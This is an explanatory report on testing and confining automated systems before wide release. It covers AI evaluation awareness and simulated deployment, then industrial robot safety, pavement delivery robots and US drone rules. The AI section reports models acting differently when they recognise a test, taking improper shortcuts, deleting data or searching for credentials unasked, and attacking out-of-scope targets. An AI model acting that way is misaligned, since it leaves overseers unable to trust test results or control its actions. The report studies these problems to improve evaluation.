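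*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how developers of language models can also run a system without letting it act. They take past conversations with real users, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each one, and have the new model write the next reply, which nobody receives. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, while another model simulated the software tools. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers.

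The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But in 9.6% of tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

### Models that can recognise a test

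Developers may overfit a driving system to a test track by tuning it there. A language model can also recognise that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness and may change its behaviour. It can respond to signs in the test, such as an overly neat scenario, and to what it believes the test is for.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly, but this assumes the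 models answered honestly. Every model judged text written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, so a benchmark with a different mix of transcript authors could have ranked the models differently.

Other researchers look at what models write while they reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found explicit mentions of being in a test in 41.1% of its samples from Astra, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. These counts can miss a great deal of awareness that models don't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied had internal activity that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts, regardless of what they wrote. In June 2026, Anthropic described evaluation awareness in its Claude Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not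 always verbalized". Awareness is also more visible in some tests than in others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned it in the paper's own test environments, though the researchers call their count a lower bound.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

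Other experiments have found large effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a summary of a talk by the head of Apollo Research, reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. This pattern should worry assessors most, because it makes a model look safer in the test than it is.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite gap. The study compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent in the middle of a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.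 The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

This may help to explain a result from the same month. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting improper shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence, so the result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen. The previous version, Fable 5.1, showed little change, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative and, because such runs are expensive, tested only this line, the most telling of the changes tried in an earlier post. If the result holds up, evidence that a model behaves the same when told about a test may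 no longer hold after the next update.

Developers publish more about how often models recognise tests than about how this changes the models' behaviour. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

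### What this does to evidence from confined trials

Some evaluators have stopped drawing conclusions from affected tests. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised the tests so often that the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model for a similar reason. Apollo reported its findings on Astra but said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

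Bad behaviour in a test is hard to interpret too. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, the model sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and it often reasoned that the environment might be fake. This suspicion doesn't show that the model would stay within scope in a real setting, because in earlier real incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before they overstepped.

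More testing of the same kind may not help, as the two-city model shows. Let City A be the test and City B real use. An AI model that behaves well because it recognises the test is the "flawless in A, bad in B" possibility, and it will keep passing however many tests are run. The assessor needs a reason to believe that behaviour in real use is no worse than in the test. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison provides one for their six models on their tests, but the direction of the gap seems to depend on the model and on what it takes the test to be measuring, so each new model needs its own comparison.

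Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how recognisable each test is alongside its results, and that any safety case built on a recognisable test allow for different behaviour in deployment. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with simulated deployment, adversarial audits and monitoring of models in training and in use. Simulated deployment can provide an estimate before release, but the 9.6% awareness rate is a warning about its limits. A direct comparison needs real use of the new model, which can begin on a small scale. OpenAI first put Astra through alignment tests that could block its internal use. Its own staff then used the model under restrictions before OpenAI made it more widely available inside the company, with monitors that could summon a person to stop it.

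## Industrial and delivery robots: from fenced cells to shared floors and pavements

The oldest way to confine a robot is to put it behind a fence. Layne (2023) recounts in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* that US car makers began installing industrial robots in the 1960s. One of the first jobs was pulling parts out of a die-casting machine. Such an arm repeats a programmed path at full force whether or not someone is standing in the way. Engineers therefore surround it with a fenced cell and fit the gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when anyone opens the gate. Where parts have to pass in and out, the gate can be replaced by a light curtain, a row of beams across the opening that stops the robot when something breaks one.

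Such a system has three parts. A sensor detects the person, a safety controller orders the stop, and a pair of heavy electrical switches called contactors cuts power to the motors. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), engineers at Siemens, quote the company's reliability figures for one such chain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. It should have 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 136 million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of the components, the duplication of critical parts and the share of faults that self-checks catch, rather than by running the chain for that long. They can avoid the enormous test distances that self-driving cars would need because the chain only has to cut the power, and an arm without power comes to a harmless standstill.

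The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) notes in the introduction to its technical specification ISO/TS 15066 that keeping operators outside the fence often makes it impossible to automate work that needs a person's help.

### Working without the fence

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, listed four ways for people and robots to share a space but gave few details. ISO/TS 15066 supplied the details in 2016, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated it, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*.

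The simplest method is a safety-rated monitored stop. When a worker steps in, the robot halts with its motors still powered, and the safety system checks that it doesn't move. The worker and the robot take turns using the same floor. Another method is hand guiding, in which the worker leads the arm directly.

Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot keep moving while people are nearby, as long as it can stop before touching anyone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a setup in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are clear. It slows as a worker crosses the warning field, running at half speed when the worker is halfway across, and stops when the worker reaches the protective field.

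The protective field has to be large enough to cover the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowable between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the formula and an example with a small robot arm:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
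|---|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.8 m/s × (0.08 s + 0.15 s) | 0.184 m |
| v_r T_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.3 m/s × 0.08 s | 0.024 m |
| S_s | The robot's braking distance | ½ × 0.3 m/s × 0.15 s | 0.023 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | | 0.08 m |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | | 0.02 m |
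| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's position | | 0.02 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | | 0.35 m |

More than half of the 35 centimetres comes from the person's own movement. The example assumes the person moves at a slow 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. At 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed that ISO prescribes for placing light curtains, the distance rises to 53 centimetres.

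A controller can also calculate the fastest safe speed from the robot's distance to a person, using a formula in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). Suppose a robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and has a sensing allowance of 0.1 metres. If someone is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the robot may approach at about 1.4 metres per second when they are two metres apart, but at only 0.25 metres per second when they are half a metre apart. A robot that works beside people all day will therefore move slowly for much of the day, unless the layout keeps them apart.

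Power and force limiting instead allows the robot to touch people and restricts how hard. ISO distinguishes a blow, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, where it is trapped against something. An annex to the 2025 revision lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, which ISO/TS 15066 had based on pain thresholds. The permitted speed then follows from the energy of the collision:

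v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

Here F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the contact, and m_r and m_h are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. Halving the permitted force halves the permitted speed, and so does making the contact four times stiffer. A heavier arm must also move more slowly. Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation monitoring or an ordinary fence will often remain the better choice for jobs that need higher speeds.

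The 2025 revision made the separation formula binding and requires installers to measure contact forces. The limits apply to the whole application, so an arm that passes with a rounded gripper may fail with a sharp one. The revision also requires protection against tampering, because where a software setting replaces a fence, anyone who can change the setting can remove the protection.

### What the death and injury records count

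Layne searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to check that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, 34 involving stationary robots and seven mobile ones. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

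A fence can't prevent many of these deaths, because somebody has to go inside when the machine jams. In 1984, a robot arm struck and killed a worker who had entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power. Layne recommends keeping people out of the cell during normal operation and shutting off and locking out all power for other work.

The number of deaths stayed fairly steady, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Over roughly the same period, annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This is weak evidence that the risk per robot fell, because worldwide installations are a poor measure of how many robots American workers were near. Layne believes the keyword search missed some deaths.

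The study doesn't separate fenced from collaborative robots. Ten descriptions mentioned a cell, cage or curtain, but the other 31 may have left out a barrier that was there. Most of the cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, so they are mainly evidence about fenced robots and provide little evidence on whether removing the fence made work safer.

Records of nonfatal injuries have similar limits. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analyses the descriptions in severe injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, and asks for more detailed reports. It recommends guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. A sensor that reliably detects a person approaching a robot may still miss a hand already inside it. The paper also singles out finger amputations as the injury to mitigate after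 contact.

A fair comparison would need injuries per hour worked at similar sites with and without fences. For warehouses, it would also need to include injuries that didn't involve contact with a robot. When robots bring shelves to a worker, the worker walks less but may lift and reach more often, and a search for robot accidents would miss any resulting shoulder strain.

### From warehouse floors to humanoids

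In one common warehouse layout, robots carry shelves across a floor that people stay off, while workers pick goods at its edge. Other mobile robots share aisles with workers, so each robot's protective field has to move with it and change size with its speed and load.

Robots can also injure people when they restart. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again and crushed the worker. Restarting once the way is clear is useful in an aisle, but it can kill someone who is repairing the robot. Ding and colleagues' system uses the standard remedy of staying stopped after any safety stop until a person resets it.

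Wheeled robots stay upright when a safety system cuts their power, but a walking humanoid falls, possibly onto the person the system was meant to protect. Its safe state is standing still, which requires its motors, sensors and balancing software to keep working. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because ordinary machine safety assumes that a machine becomes safe when it does nothing.

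In one work cell, a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, carried cubes between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the perimeter and a light curtain guarded the open side. Established methods could be used to assess the curtain and safety controller, but not what happened after the stop command reached the robot. The robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated, and nobody has established how often its balancing software fails.

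Even when everything works, the robot is slow to stop. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first, and braking too sharply can topple it. The team measured stopping times between 0.3 and 1 second and estimated a worst-case total response time of about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The light curtain would have to be at least that far from the robot, and further if the robot might be walking towards it.

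The team also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and every time it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging, but by the formula for accident-free records they rule out only a failure rate above about 22% per stop, at 95% confidence. The contactors in Siemens's conventional system have a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. Some of the same engineers have helped to train a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before the robot loses that ability. Ding and colleagues think this could reduce the risk, but the monitor's probability estimates don't provide the kind of guarantee that certification needs.

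In 2026, a humanoid therefore still needs a separate cell, or an equivalent distance from people, wherever the safety case depends on a certified stop. Existing standards don't fill the gap. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories.

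The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta, a robotics supplier that takes part in the drafting. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage when the requirements can still change. This part covers only the robots, and ISO plans a second part on their installation. Both parts are for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a humanoid in a shop or a home will need another standard.

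### Delivery robots on the pavement

The second part of ISO 10218 also does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access, according to ISO's summary (2025). Workers on a shared factory floor can receive training and wear protective shoes, but pavement delivery robots, usually knee- to waist-high boxes on wheels, operate among children, wheelchair users and people looking at their phones.

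University campuses were an early testing ground for delivery robots. A campus has a single owner that can invite an operator in, but it is still a shared environment because not all pedestrians there have agreed to take part. The robot company Starship began working with the University of Wisconsin–Madison's housing and dining service in September 2019. The Badger Herald (2020) reported that the following February, a city board approved an ordinance barring delivery robots from city pavements unless the traffic engineer authorised them, with an exception for the campus robots.

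Chicago's council approved a pilot in 2022. By March 2026, Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics were running about 100 robots there, according to Hoodline (2026). Growth was less controlled in Glendale, California, and other parts of the Los Angeles area. Serve had 500 robots in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods, up from two neighbourhoods in 2023, according to ABC7's *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*. Glendale had no ordinance on the robots, so Serve could start there in January 2025 without needing approval. Some council members later said they did not know how many robots there were or who operated them, Restaurant Business reported in *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*.

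### Collisions and blocked pavements

In October 2025, a delivery robot collided with a cyclist in a bike lane in Jersey City, leaving the rider with concussion and a broken collarbone. The robot appeared to be leaving the scene when a bystander stopped it, according to New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource centre (NJDOT BPRC). These robots weigh up to 55 pounds and travel at up to five miles per hour. The centre also cites a September 2025 CBS report about a West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy who raised concerns after colliding with a delivery robot. In Chicago, two robots broke the glass of bus shelters in early 2026.

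Many complaints involve no collision. A Glendale council member reported seeing a robot with a missing wheel blocking an access ramp. Someone on foot can step around it, but a wheelchair user may have to turn back or go into the road. Toronto's accessibility committee had raised such concerns in 2021, and the city council then banned the robots from pavements and cycle lanes until a provincial pilot was in place, as Carey (2021) reported in *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*. A safety measure that counts only injuries would miss these obstructions.

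These cases cannot establish a collision rate. NJDOT BPRC describes incident reporting as inconsistent. By February 2026, more than 900 people had filled in the incident field on a Chicago petition page, *Chicago sidewalks are for people*, and some described collisions or obstruction. But people who sign a petition are not a representative sample, and some entries may describe the same robot or no incident at all.

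Companies' delivery totals are limited evidence of safety. Serve told Glendale's council in July 2026 that it had made 20,000 deliveries there since January 2025. Even if none of them had injured anyone, the injury rate could still be as high as about one in 6,700 deliveries, at 95% confidence. The total also doesn't measure how often the robots blocked a ramp.

In late August 2026, several Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement after leaving their station for the day. The company said a deployment error had made them reroute at the same time, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). This correlated failure had mild consequences, but the same mistake outside a hospital or during an evacuation could be much more serious.

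### How cities responded in 2025 and 2026

Chicago's firmest restriction came from Alderman Daniel La Spata, who held a public meeting, surveyed residents and then refused to let delivery robots expand beyond their existing areas in the 1st Ward, though those already there could stay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a state legislator asked Philadelphia's city council in May 2026 to ban or sharply limit the robots in the most congested parts of the city centre.

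Glendale came close to halting delivery robots. Restaurant Business reported that the council had approved a moratorium by three votes to two on 31 March 2026, and Serve said it was moving its robots elsewhere. ABC7 reported the following month that the council had drafted the moratorium but not yet passed it. Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program* reports that in July the council decided against an immediate moratorium and voted three to two to develop a citywide pilot.

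Glendale's staff had recommended a smaller, one-year trial with 25 robots per company in a defined area. They had surveyed 38 businesses, and the 13 restaurants using the robots rated their usefulness at 7.5 out of 10. This is evidence of demand, but pedestrians bear most of the risk. One council member objected to the defined area, arguing that every business should be able to take part. However, limiting the trial to one area would have left the city some streets without robots for comparison.

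Cities can use permits to reverse an expansion. One South Florida city now charges $100 a year per robot, bars robots from its beach and bay walks, and can suspend an operator's permit or impound robots after a six-month grace period, Miami Today reported. But Florida cities can't ban delivery robots or limit their number, according to the Miami Herald, because state law gives the robots the same rights on the pavement as pedestrians.

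## Drones: from reserved airspace to ordinary airspace

US rules require a small drone to give way to every other aircraft. Pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window. A drone has nobody on board to look, so its operator normally has to keep both the drone and the surrounding sky in view, which limits the drone to short trips. Companies that deliver parcels or inspect pipelines want to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator can't watch the drone directly.

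The simplest way to allow drones to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) is to reserve a block of airspace. The aviation authority publishes its edges, floor, ceiling and hours, and other pilots have to stay out while it is active. British BVLOS trials have often used temporary danger areas of this kind. A reserved corridor is a long, narrow version that follows a route. Inside it, the drone doesn't need to detect other aircraft, but it must stay within the boundaries, so operators use a geofence and leave a margin for wind and navigation errors.

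Reserved airspace, like the fence around a robot arm, is easy to understand but takes up room that others could use. Small planes have to fly around it, and an air ambulance may have to wait until the operator grounds its drones. Reserving enough airspace for parcel deliveries across a city would shut out much of the other low-altitude traffic. It also wouldn't protect people on the ground from a falling drone.

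In ordinary airspace, the operator needs another way to avoid collisions. The drone can detect other aircraft and keep clear of them, a capability engineers call detect and avoid. Other aircraft can broadcast their positions, drone operators can share their flight plans, and right-of-way rules can determine which aircraft gives way.

### Detecting aircraft that may not be broadcasting

Many crewed aircraft carry a transmitter called ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second. A drone or its ground station can pick up the signal with a receiver called ADS-B In. According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a U.S. Government Accountability Office report, one drone company could detect broadcasting aircraft a few miles away.

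That distance gives the drone time to move. Suppose a helicopter flying at 50 metres per second and a drone flying at 25 are heading straight for each other. The gap closes at 75 metres per second, so a signal received three miles away gives the drone about 64 seconds to move. A camera that first picks out the helicopter at one kilometre gives it 13 seconds. If the helicopter pilot has to avoid the drone and first sees it at 300 metres, the pilot has four seconds.

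But many of the aircraft a drone is likely to meet don't broadcast their position. The FAA requires ADS-B Out mainly around large airports and at higher altitudes, while small drones generally fly no higher than 400 feet. Crop dusters and some helicopters fly that low outside the areas where ADS-B Out is required. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power a transmitter, and police and military crews may have permission to switch theirs off. Hills can also block the signal.

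Other sensors can find aircraft that don't broadcast their position, though each has weaknesses. Cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds, and clouds can block their view. Microphones can recognise the sound of a propeller but also pick up wind and road traffic, so they work best in quiet, remote places. Ground radar works at night, but its range can be short and it is hard to move.

New York State built a 50-mile drone corridor between Syracuse and Rome around ground-based sensors. Rather than excluding other aircraft, as a reserved corridor would, it confines drones to the area where the operator can detect them, so extending the corridor means installing more equipment.

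By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 individual waivers for BVLOS flights, and GAO found that most relied on ADS-B In. Yet officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid aircraft. The waivers are compatible with that view if they limit the risk in other ways, such as by keeping drones close to buildings, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. Relying on ADS-B is harder to reconcile with it once drones fly almost anywhere.

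Pilots' groups want drones to carry ADS-B In plus a second kind of sensor. The FAA sees a benefit in having both, because ADS-B depends on GPS. Jamming GPS could disable ADS-B on many drones at once, while a camera would still work. A drone company objected that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and therefore more dangerous if it hits an aircraft.

### Keeping drones away from one another

The FAA generally prohibits small drones from broadcasting their positions over ADS-B because large numbers of them could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft rely on. Drone operators are instead developing traffic-management services that share flight plans over a network.

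Before a flight, the operator submits a plan showing which blocks of airspace its drone will occupy and when. If another operator has already reserved one of those blocks for the same time, the drone takes a different route or waits. During the flight, the service checks that each drone stays within its plan and alerts other operators if it strays. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports that in July 2024 the FAA for the first time authorised several companies to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in the same airspace in North Texas under such a system.

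The FAA concluded from drone operations in North Texas that the industry can govern many aspects of traffic management itself. The companies there had promised to follow a common technical standard, so the conclusion may not hold for a competitor that gains by claiming more airspace than it needs. Sharing flight plans also does not protect a drone from a helicopter whose pilot has not filed one.

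### How SORA scores a flight

European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to decide how much evidence a drone operator must provide. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, develops the method. SORA scores the risk to people on the ground separately from the risk to other aircraft, then combines the scores into a level from I to VI. At higher levels, operators need more reliable equipment, better training and stronger proof of both.

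Consider a delivery drone with a two-metre wingspan, flying BVLOS at 300 feet over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. In version 2.5 of the method, its size, speed and the population beneath it give a ground score of 6. The operator can subtract a point by showing that most people below are indoors and another by fitting a suitable parachute, which leaves 4. Reserving the airspace doesn't change that score, but it does change the air risk:

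| | Reserved airspace | Ordinary uncontrolled airspace |
|---|---|---|
| Ground score after deductions | 4 | 4 |
| Air risk class, from a (lowest) to d | a | c |
| Share of potential mid-air collisions the drone must avoid | No requirement | About two-thirds |
| Overall level | III | IV |
| Approximate limit on losses of control | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |

By the rule of three, showing the lower rate with 95% confidence from flight hours alone would take 30,000 hours without a loss of control, compared with 3,000 for the higher rate. Ten drones that each fly four hours a day would take 75 days to complete 3,000 hours and about two years to complete 30,000.

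Reserving the airspace doesn't always lower the level. Without the parachute, the ground score would be 5 and the flight would be level IV in either kind of airspace. Over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, the same drone with only the parachute deduction would be level II in both kinds of airspace. A flight over farmland in ordinary airspace can therefore need less proof than a flight over a suburb in reserved airspace.

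SORA's categories are coarse, so a small difference in population can move a flight from one score to the next. The initial air risk class depends on the type of airspace rather than the number of aircraft in it, although operators can submit evidence that local traffic is lighter than the class implies.

The two-thirds requirement shows why broadcasting matters so much. Suppose a drone avoids 95% of the collisions it would otherwise have with broadcasting aircraft but none of those with silent ones. If a share b of its potential collisions involve broadcasting aircraft, the fraction of collisions that remain is:

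R = 1 − 0.95b

To bring R down to 0.33, the limit SORA sets for class c, b has to be at least 71%. If the drone also carries a camera that avoids half the collisions with silent aircraft, 38% is enough. An authority can therefore meet the limit by getting more aircraft to broadcast or by requiring better sensors on drones. A national average for b is of limited use, because b may be much lower in a county full of crop dusters than in a city.

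### From test sites to BEYOND

The United States has tried to gather evidence and expand drone flights at the same time. After Congress ordered the FAA to integrate drones in 2012, the agency designated test sites where companies and researchers could try out new technologies. The seven sites had hosted about 15,000 test flights since 2015, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020). The FAA intended the results to support its decisions on integration, but GAO found that the agency had not fully used them and had no plan to analyse them.

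Research at one test site helped the FAA write a noise standard. But the agency had not used the main database of test flights, according to Nextgov's *FAA Isn’t Using the Troves of Data It’s Collecting on Drone Integration* (2020). Officials cited conversations with site users as another form of data, though conversations can reveal a problem without establishing how often it occurs. The FAA adopted an analysis plan in September 2020.

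Meanwhile, commercial flights had begun outside the test sites. From 2014 the FAA granted companies individual exemptions, with film-makers among the first. In 2016 a general rule, Part 107, replaced most of these exemptions. It allows drones weighing less than 55 pounds to fly at low altitude without individual approval, provided that the operator keeps them in sight and gives way to other aircraft. In effect, Part 107 opened much of the ordinary low-altitude airspace to drones by relying on operators to watch for other aircraft. An operator who wanted to fly a drone out of sight still needed a waiver and had to explain how the drone would avoid other aircraft.

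The Integration Pilot Program (2017 to 2020) was meant to provide experience with more complex flights. Nine state, local and tribal bodies worked with companies on tasks such as delivering medical samples, inspecting power lines and rebaiting traps for feral hogs. The program included more than 21,000 flights, and the FAA issued the first two air-carrier certificates for drone delivery (FAA, 2021). The agency called its approach "operations first" because it granted waivers and exemptions first and used the experience to write rules later. It also tested a new method for assessing drone risks.

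The FAA judged that the flights had produced enough data to support strong safety cases, but that operators still had to build a new safety case for each operating environment. It acknowledged that approving flights beyond visual line of sight one at a time might not work as demand grew. The pandemic stopped noise tests for all but one participant.

A successor programme, BEYOND, began in October 2020 to move from waivers to standing rules. The FAA counts 70,563 flights in its first phase, including 48,383 beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Most of these flights, however, do not provide evidence about flying without a person watching the sky.

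In June 2025 the Transportation Department's Inspector General published an audit covering more than 44,000 of the BVLOS flights. McNabb reports that fewer than 763 of them, about 2%, had no visual observer, a person on the ground who watches for other aircraft. On the rest, a clean record could be due as much to the observer as to the technology. Even if none of the 763 had involved a near miss, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 250 flights, at 95% confidence. Two participants flew 95% of the BVLOS flights, so the results also provide little evidence about other places and types of work. Participants met only one of the programme's six operational targets.

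Even the figure of 763 is uncertain. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, the FAA had recorded one operator's flights as having an observer, but the operator told auditors that they had none. The auditors also found that the FAA was not using comprehensive data to inform its rules. It had stopped collecting information on social and economic benefits, although this was one of the programme's goals.

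Approvals grew much faster than this evidence. The FAA approved 1,229 BVLOS operations in 2020 and 26,870 in 2023. It also cut the average processing time for a drone delivery company's air-carrier certificate from two and a half years to between six and eight months. Approvals may have sped up because staff had become familiar with the applications, and the audit doesn't show that the approved flights were unsafe.

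The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026) is more favourable, crediting the programme with critical safety data that informed the coming BVLOS rule. The audit is better evidence of how well the FAA used the data, because the auditors checked the records and had no programme to promote.

BEYOND's second phase formally began in 2025, but the department announced its main expansion on 27 August 2026. The FAA will double the programme by adding up to eight lead participants, which could make it less dependent on two of its lead participants. The new phase will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

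### Who gives way under Part 108

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule that would make drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) routine. Drones would have to detect and avoid other aircraft, and companies could provide traffic-management services under standing rules. The most disputed provision would change the right-of-way rules.

A crewed aircraft would keep priority over a Part 108 drone if it broadcast its position through ADS-B Out or an approved portable device. Otherwise, it would have to give way to a drone that was broadcasting. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists three exceptions. A crewed aircraft would keep priority without broadcasting when arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), and over the most densely populated areas. For example, a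 crop duster without a transmitter would have priority while taking off from an airport, but would have to give way to a broadcasting parcel drone over an open field.

But the crop duster's pilot may not know the drone is there. Drones are small, and the rules generally bar them from transmitting on ADS-B. They broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, but it wasn't designed for use in cockpits. A researcher told GAO that the signal's range varies so much, even among transmitters that meet the FAA's standards, that a pilot might detect one drone in time to avoid it and another far too late. The US Hang Gliding & Paragliding Association argued in 2022 that its members can't give way to machines that are hard to see and are faster and more manoeuvrable than they are.

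Buying a transmitter is still only a partial solution. The FAA has written standards for a simpler beacon for aircraft without ADS-B, but no manufacturer has produced one, partly because of development costs. The agency now plans to define requirements for a cheap portable device that could work in any crewed aircraft. When the government tested portable ADS-B units in 2024, the signal weakened depending on the aircraft's structure and on where and at what angle the pilot mounted the unit, and these losses could compound.

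Some pilots also worry that the authorities will use the broadcasts to track them and enforce noise rules. The law bars the FAA from opening a non-criminal investigation solely because of ADS-B data, but the agency can use the data once it has opened one for another reason.

Exceptions near heliports protect a helicopter that isn't broadcasting its position only if the drone operator knows where the heliports are. ASSURE (2021), a university research alliance's report on small drones entering protected airspace, recommends marking heliports on aviation charts.

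The drone industry argues that drones detect other aircraft most dependably when those aircraft broadcast their position. Cameras and microphones, it says, are less reliable and add weight that makes drones more dangerous in a collision. A pilot who carries the planned portable device would keep priority over drones everywhere. In 2022 an FAA advisory committee that included industry and public-interest groups recommended that crewed aircraft without suitable equipment give way to drones. In its response, the FAA identified a serious gap, since police and military crews permitted to fly without broadcasting may also be unable to give way.

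Some commenters on the proposal wanted the FAA to go further and require every crewed aircraft at low altitude to broadcast. According to Unmanned Airspace, they considered this the only workable protection.

Right of way doesn't keep two aircraft apart if neither can detect the other. It affects safety mainly by giving pilots a reason to broadcast and by influencing which sensors drones must carry. Under the earlier assumptions, if half of potential collisions involve broadcasting aircraft, a drone with both ADS-B In and a camera would still have 27.5% of the collisions it would have with neither. If the rule led operators to drop the camera, the risk would rise unless at least 76% of potential collisions involved broadcasting aircraft. The proposal could therefore improve safety if most low-flying pilots bought transmitters, but reduce it if few did.

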